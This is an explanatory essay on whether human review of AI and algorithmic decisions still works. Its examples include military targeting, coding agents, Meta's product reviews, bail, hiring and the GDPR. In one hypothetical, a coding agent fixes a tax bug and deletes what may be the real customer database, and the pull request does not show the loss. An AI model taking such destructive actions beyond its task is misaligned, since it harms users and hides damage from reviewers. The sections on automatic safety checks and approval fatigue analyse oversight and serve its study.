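Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a stricter test in a separate bill, which would require an AI system for the use of force to make no more errors than trained human operators. The early version of Maven would have failed that test on tanks. Just Security compared the Senate's proposals and found that they dealt with authority, training and testing but left open how much time and information a reviewer needs. A commander could comply with most of them and still give an officer 20 seconds per target.

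The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command that Hegseth proposed two months earlier.

### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could relieve the pressure by binding rivals at the same time, as market-wide trading halts do for stock exchanges. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued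 that the laws of war already covered these weapons.

The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

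Most UN member states would accept binding rules, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They could negotiate a treaty without the countries that object, but that treaty would not slow a race among the powers outside it. Even a treaty that everyone signed might leave much targeting untouched. The UN's definition of autonomous weapons covers only systems that act without human intervention, so Lavender and Maven fall outside it as long as somebody clicks "approve".

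### Anthropic's refusal

The AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, tried to set limits that governments had not. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred it from military contracts, and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

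Anthropic had not objected to human-approved targeting, so its conditions would not have kept Claude away from Maven's target lists even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Claude reportedly helped to organise the 1,000 attacks on the first day in Iran.

Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon some delay and trouble but did not leave it without a supplier. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn statement that Grok, a model from the rival company xAI, had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. A refusal by one company removes a capability only if its rivals refuse too or cannot match its product. The rivals had a strong reason to accept, because the Pentagon is a very large customer and had just shown how it would treat a company that refused. The dispute did help draw attention to the issue. Liang attributes the Senate's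 wave of bills to unease over the administration's AI policy changes, and the treatment of Anthropic was one of the most visible results of those changes.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The court found "ample support" for the label, one judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

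Even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to switch from Claude to another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A final court victory would therefore protect a supplier from further punishment for refusing, but the Pentagon could still build the weapon with another company's model.

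## Are technology companies still reviewing what their AI systems do?

Anthropic and its rivals sell *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps instead of answering a single question. Programmers use agents the most. Many no longer approve each step an agent takes, but people at the leading AI companies still direct most of the work.

### Where an agent asks for permission

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model connected to a program called a harness. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the model uses the outcome to plan the next one. The harness can also stop and ask a person for approval before it acts. The approval requirement is therefore a software setting, which a user can often change in seconds.

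Suppose an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it:

1. The agent searches the shop's code and finds two places that add the tax.
2. It removes one of them.
3. It runs the shop's tests, and one fails because a test database is out of date.
4. It deletes the database and builds a new one.
5. It runs the tests again. They pass, and it submits a *pull request*, a proposal to add the new code to the shared program.

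At first the programmer is a human in the loop, approving every edit and command. At step 4 the programmer can notice that the command would delete the real customer database instead of the test copy. After dozens of harmless requests, the programmer tells the harness to stop asking for approval and becomes a human on the loop, who only watches. But the deletion may take less than a second, so watching helps only if the agent has announced its plan. Eventually the programmer starts three agents, goes to lunch and reads only the pull requests. The programmer still decides whether to accept the code, but is out of the loop for every step before that. The tax fix looks correct in the pull request even if step 4 destroyed the customer records, because the deletion isn't part of the new code.

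### How often people approve, and what they miss

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like any low override rate, this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To find out, Anthropic had a research company plant errors. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage.) Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic check, a classifier that blocks risky actions. The published totals imply these results:

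| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automatic check allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing, much like the underwriters in Freddie Mac's contest. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

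The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic didn't report how many safe commands each side blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since business customers who use the automatic check submit about 25% more pull requests. Still, these flaws probably don't account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

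Evidence from real use is weaker. In Anthropic's review of sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users had chosen between the two, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier jobs.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

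Many users were not reviewing requests carefully before the automatic check was introduced. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands. The check makes those users safer. Programmers who did read each request lose more, though the experiment suggests few did.

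People appear to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject some because they changed their minds rather than because the plan was wrong, but they are clearly not approving plans by reflex.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people's habits changed before the automatic check became the default. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.)

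Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw their agents but had moved from approving actions to monitoring them. The rise in interruptions supports this, but it is measured per turn. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of turns means slightly fewer interruptions per action than a beginner makes. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

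People were less involved in harder work. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's interface for software developers, 87% of those for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. A complex task has more steps, so approving every step takes longer. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But this leaves the agent to decide when to consult a person, and it won't ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect.

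Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company could therefore require human approval only for those. In a task of 250 actions, that would mean about two requests, few enough for a person to read properly. But software has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to classify them, and an agent that mistakes a customer database for a test copy would not request approval before deleting it.

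### The evidence for approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call the loss of attention after repeated requests *approval fatigue*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", both within a session and over years. They did not run an experiment, and the evidence they cite varies in strength.

The claim that people stop reading requests is the best supported. The paper relies partly on accounts from developers, one of whom called the work "stultifying". Anthropic's experiment provides more direct evidence, because testers were less likely to catch the dangerous request after seeing more requests. Some of that decline could have another cause, since the testers who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one may have been those who clicked fastest.

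Programmers may also be checking the wrong things. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the tax example, a developer who made both assumptions would have approved deleting the customer records.

The claim that supervising agents erodes people's skills over time is less certain. Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants makes it plausible, and the paper cites several studies of skill loss among people who use AI or other automation. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. None of the cited studies followed supervisors of agents for years to see whether they got worse at supervising.

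Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, developers train the next model on those approvals, and the model produces more such summaries. They argue for this possibility but do not measure it. A company could test for it by checking whether approval rates rise between model versions while the share of planted errors that reviewers catch falls.

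One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. According to the paper, the two differ because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as it works. Anthropic's usage figures partly support the objection, because experienced users did change how they supervised agents. But they did so by approving fewer individual actions, which doesn't show that people can learn to stay alert through hundreds of requests.

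The paper's remedies include planting errors, enforcing breaks, rotating staff and reviewing related actions as a batch. It also recommends a reviewer who does not benefit from approval, which rules out a programmer who wants the tax bug fixed before lunch. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that force them to think before accepting an answer, so an agent maker that adopts some of these remedies may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

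### Who reviews the code?

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by spring 2026. Google says human developers then review the code. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as of September 2026, and between 80% and 90% at Anthropic and OpenAI.

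In October 2026 Google DeepMind also reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to Huxiu, the company counted a pull request as fully autonomous if a person had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, and 11.9% qualified. The rest ranged from work an engineer partly rewrote to work that may have needed only three short instructions.

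The figure therefore measures how much people direct the AI, and is only weak evidence of how carefully they check it. An engineer may read every line of the code or none of it, however many instructions they gave. The figure does show that people were still making many of the decisions about what to build and how. This is compatible with the view of the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who in November called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

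Review has become the slow part of the work. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it, and gives an enormous pull request of her own as an example. If a change takes *a* hours to write and *r* hours to review, and AI makes the writing *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

(*a* + *r*) / (*a*/*k* + *r*)

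This is a form of Amdahl's law, under which the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one to review, and AI writes ten times faster. The job shrinks from 5 hours to 1.4, so the team works 3.6 times as fast. If the team also drops the review, the job takes 0.4 hours and the speedup is 12.5 times. Dropping review would have saved a fifth of the time before AI and now saves more than two-thirds, even though the review still takes an hour.

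A manager who sees a rival release features three times as fast has a strong reason to ask whether a person needs to review every change. Programmers at the company that told its staff to double their output came under similar pressure, and reviewers there commented on far fewer changes. Dropping some review can be sensible in software because, as Reid and colleagues point out, programs can check code automatically and errors surface quickly. But a test only finds the problems its author thought of, and some errors can't be reversed. A company can often undo a faulty change to a website's layout within minutes, but not a leak of customers' data.

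### Meta's product reviews

Before Meta changes Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, it assesses whether the change could violate users' privacy, harm children or help false information spread. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Previously, human assessors usually had to approve a feature before a team could launch it. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI, which lists the risks and the conditions the team must meet. The team itself then confirms that it has met them.

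Meta said that it wanted to simplify decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones and auditing the results, and that people would still examine new or complicated issues. Many product changes are trivial, such as a new button colour, and automating their review gives specialists more time for more serious ones, such as a feature aimed at teenagers. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

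Former employees objected that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk for the public. Zvika Krieger, once Meta's director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

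The questionnaire is the weakest point of the process, because the people who want to launch a feature are the ones who describe it to the AI. A team that doesn't realise its feature reveals users' locations won't mention it, and the AI may then classify the feature as low-risk, so no person reviews it. A human assessor could make the same mistake, but could also ask the team a question that wasn't on the form. Suppose a company assesses 10,000 changes a year, automates 9,000 of those assessments and wrongly classifies 1% of the 9,000 changes as low-risk. Ninety risky changes would then reach users before any specialist had looked at them.

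Regulation limited how far Meta could automate its product reviews. Its agreements with the US Federal Trade Commission require it to review products for privacy risks, so it could not abolish the reviews. According to the documents, its Irish headquarters would keep control of product and data decisions in the European Union. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

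### One company slows down

Anthropic removed a human check from its customers' default settings in the summer, but it later delayed its own work on a new model. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had pushed back the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was to allow time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect it better against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

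The company will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for its own research on making AI more capable. Without the wait, a new model would start helping to build its successor at once. The delay gives staff time to look for faults first, though two weeks may not be enough.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

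Forecasters expect the effect on AI progress to be small. Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project's response, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model and finds that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day one by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on a speculative model of how AI speeds up its own development, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

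A small direct effect could still matter if other companies followed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits turn down Anthropic's rivals and cite some responsible practice as the reason, the rivals almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but replies that competition from Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, but Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

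Amodei does want a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for such research. Both insurers in the two-firm game would welcome that kind of rule. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases.

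## Do people who stay in the loop improve the decisions?

If reviewers add more errors than they remove, the public benefits when competition pushes them out. Freddie Mac's underwriters, for example, would have made results worse by overriding its program. Outside lending, the best evidence comes from hiring and the courts.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms' main problem was turnover. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks of that time were spent in paid training.

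Offices began using the test at different times, so the researchers could compare offices with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then counted "exceptions", in which a manager hired one applicant but not a better-rated one, and divided the count by the maximum possible. Suppose three green and two lower-rated yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Two greens are left without a job while a yellow is hired, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the exception rate is one-third.

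Managers made exceptions at an average rate of 22%. Among managers at the same office with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was about ten percentage points higher made hires who stayed 6% less time. When managers hired a red applicant first and a green one from the same group later, the greens stayed about 14% longer. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for better work, because those who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers.

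Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at groups with many green applicants. They expect a manager's judgment to be worth more in skilled jobs. The managers in the study also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

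### Judges who overruled a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

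Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The lenient judges' results therefore give an estimate of how the defendants strict judges detained would have behaved. The researchers used that estimate to calculate what would have happened if the algorithm had released as many people as each judge did, starting with the lowest scores. Keeping the number equal matters because a judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it.

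Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar kinds of defendants, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, which the algorithm ignored, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. After one of them dealt with someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge's release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms,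 Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

This is strong evidence against the kind of review these judges carried out. They usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out. Restricting overrides to the best judges would also be hard, because the study could estimate the share of such judges much more reliably than it could identify them.

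### What the experiments find

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026 the same researchers followed it with an analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. Both report results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

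*g* = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / spread of the scores

where the spread is the standard deviation. A *g* of 0.5 is a medium-sized gain.

| People working with AI, compared with | Experiments from 2020–23 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. In the earlier experiments, the result depended heavily on which was better. Adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone where people were better, while adding people produced a loss of 0.54 relative to AI alone where AI was better.

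In one experiment, combining people with an AI gave less accurate results than the AI alone on one task and more accurate results on another. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves rather than the AI.

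The 2026 analysis has weaknesses. AI agents found and read the papers, people did only small audits, and only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI working alone. But it agrees with the earlier analysis, and the two share almost no studies.

Individual studies vary more. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that outperformed them. But *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o did better with a person than alone. People even improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

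The most encouraging result concerns default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond to a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an AI tool did better than unaided people at checking each legal requirement, but that people using the tool did better than the tool alone on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced it. If people reduce accuracy mainly where the AI working alone is more accurate than they are, stronger models will make these losses more common unless people's role changes.

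### When an override helps

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 150 wrong. A reviewer overrides 100 of the 1,000, or 10%. An override corrects an error if the machine's decision was wrong and adds one if it was right.

| | Right in 40% of overrides | Right in 60% of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 150 | 150 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40 | 60 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 60 | 40 |
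| **Errors at the end** | **170** | **130** |

If the reviewer overrides a share *o* of cases and is right in a share *r* of those, the error rate changes by

*o* × (1 − 2*r*)

so review helps only if *r* is above one-half.

The reviewer whose overrides are right 40% of the time does better than chance, since random overrides would be right only 15% of the time and would leave 220 errors. This reviewer has a fair idea of where the machine goes wrong but overrides it too often. If the reviewer felt sure about 30 of the 100 overrides and was right about 21 of those, making only those 30 would leave 138 errors.

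A more accurate machine needs fewer overrides. If it gets only 30 decisions wrong, a reviewer who still overrides 100 will correct at most 30 errors and add at least 70. Anyone who overrides more than twice as many decisions as the machine gets wrong will add more errors than they correct.

The one-half threshold assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm. Like the score at which a platform removes posts, it should be lower when leaving a wrong decision in place does more harm than reversing a right one. An officer should therefore call off a strike even when the probability that the target is a school is much less than one half.

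A reviewer can be right more often by using information the machine doesn't have. The best bail judges and the lenders with a slider used facts that the algorithm left out, and perhaps the brokers on the New York trading floor did too. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) found that human checkpoints in AI-assisted social science improved reliability most on an unfamiliar historical dataset, where the language model was probably weakest.

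Reviewers also need to learn which of their doubts were justified. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was *g* = +0.12 in those experiments and −0.17 in the rest. Explanations from the AI were associated with a gain when participants got feedback (+0.30) and a loss when they didn't (−0.31). The evidence is tentative, because no experiment had randomly assigned which participants got feedback. Many real reviewers get no feedback either; a bail judge, for example, never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

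The third way to improve on the machine is for people to stop reviewing what it does well, which means that no one checks everything. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task.

### Automation bias and lost skill

Reviewers often miss the errors that matter most. In 2021 Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students to predict other people's maths results using an estimate. They report in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, that students who could adjust the estimate made it less accurate. The students were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and they changed an algorithm's estimates less often than nearly identical estimates from people.

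*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions about which an AI had low confidence. When participants saw the AI's two leading answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time if it was right and 61% if it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time, so scepticism would not have helped them much without knowledge of the subject.

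Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. It also cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits, so deference to a tool does not always grow with time.

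Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a screen that showed reviewers an AI agent's assumptions. Reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final verdicts were no more accurate.

There is less evidence on whether people lose skill after years of working with automation. The typical experiment in the 2024 analysis lasted one session of about 30 cases, which is too short to show such a loss. In one of the few direct measurements, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found a growth that could become cancerous in 28% of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22% of those done without it afterwards. The study covered only about three months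 before and three months after the introduction, and other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it makes reviewers less useful as checks and leaves a hospital worse off when the AI fails.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Studies of accuracy count an act of mercy as a mistake. Suppose a tenant pays the rent a day late because of a parent's funeral, and the lease allows a late fee. A program that charges the fee has applied the rule correctly, but a landlord may waive the fee anyway. The bail study could leave mercy out because the law required those judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but in many other decisions, discretion to be lenient is part of the job.

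People may also want a decision made by someone who can explain it and reconsider it. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about oversight focus on the professional who uses the AI. Ji would instead ask whether the person affected by a decision can understand, question and reshape it. By this standard, a reviewer who never speaks to that person adds little, even if the review is accurate.

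Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, argues that the speed of a decision can change its purpose. Lenders use credit scores to decide whom to trust, but borrowers also learn from them what good financial behaviour is. When a score changed about once a month, a borrower could make up for a slip before the next update. When a score changes constantly, every slip counts immediately, which leaves "fewer opportunities for grace". Some car lenders install devices that disable a car as soon as the borrower misses a payment, mainly for people with poor credit. Borrowers with better scores get time to pay. Speed can also shift work elsewhere, as when a platform saves time on removals but then needs people to handle the appeals.

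Susser does not think slower is always better, and gives the right to a speedy trial as a counterexample. Much of the argument also supports delay and a right of appeal more than it supports a human reviewer. A lender could program its device to wait ten days before a shutdown, which would give the borrower more time than an employee who approves each one in a second.

Accountability is another common reason to keep a person, since voters can remove a judge but not an algorithm. But accountability does not always improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon after, while defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

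### What people say they prefer

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch reply to critics of automation that many people would choose the algorithm over a human. They had roughly 4,000 Americans imagine one of four decisions about a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a medical trial or a traffic fine. They assigned each person a human or an algorithm to make the decision, described both, and offered a chance to switch.

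Overall, 52% of participants chose the algorithm. *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the researchers' own summary for Brookings, reports that the share was 61% when the algorithm offered a better price and 43% when it did not. When one decision-maker made fewer errors, 74% chose that one. For the traffic fine, 56% wanted a person.

The survey is good evidence that people don't always want a human to decide, but weaker evidence that they would give one up in practice. Most people encounter these systems with no information about accuracy, and under that condition 65% of respondents chose the human. Most respondents also kept whichever decision-maker they had been assigned, so many preferences were mild. Bambauer and Risch deliberately left out grave decisions such as criminal sentences, where the arguments for mercy and explanation are strongest.

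People may also accept an algorithm more readily if a person can correct it. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, 66% of participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human adviser when they had to accept the estimate as it stood. The share was seven percentage points higher when they could adjust the estimate, but their adjustments made the estimates less accurate.

### The moral crumple zone

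A person who stays in the loop may be blamed for a failure despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected in a confusing situation, and the pilots had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the public discussion nevertheless centred on their mistakes.

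A later case is less clear-cut. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators also blamed Uber for managing safety badly and doing too little to keep its drivers alert. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and could have braked, but Bainbridge had warned 35 years before the crash that people cannot keep up that kind of watch for long.

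Blame can also shift from the person to the algorithm. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. One explanation Albright offers is that a judge who follows the algorithm takes less blame if the defendant commits a crime. A judge has enough standing to deflect blame onto the algorithm, whereas a test driver or a junior claims reviewer is more likely to take blame that would otherwise fall on the company.

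This gives a company a reason to keep reviewers who correct nothing, so competition can remove human judgment from the decisions while the reviewers keep their jobs. At $150 an hour, a doctor's signature that takes 1.2 seconds costs five cents. It can be worth that if it shifts even a little of the blame for a wrong refusal from the insurer to the doctor, and a rival would gain no cost advantage by dropping it.

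## Do laws that require a human decision work?

A company may keep reviewers who correct nothing, either because they take the blame for errors or because a law requires a person. Such laws are effective against companies that openly remove people. They are much less effective against nominal review, because most of them specify little about what the person must do, and none of the main ones sets a minimum review time.

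### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

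A company may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A lender can therefore refuse applicants automatically and provide a human reviewer only for those who ask.

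Article 22's weak point is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee approves each refusal, the lender can argue that the article does not apply and that the applicant therefore has no right even to ask for a reviewer. Suppose software recommends 30,000 refusals a year and reviewers cost €30 an hour. Approving each refusal in two seconds would take about 17 hours and cost €500, while reading each file for ten minutes would take 5,000 hours and cost €150,000.

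Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they finished in 2018. They wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Courts can apply the same test. Uber dismissed several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and said that a team of employees had reviewed the cases. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers won because the appeal court examined what the reviewers had done. Most people who receive a refusal cannot afford to take their case to court for that kind of examination.

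### Two rulings on credit scores

A nominal reviewer can also work for a different company from the one that runs the automated system. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described the method only in general terms, called the details a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. By that argument, nobody owed her a full explanation, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not have the formula.

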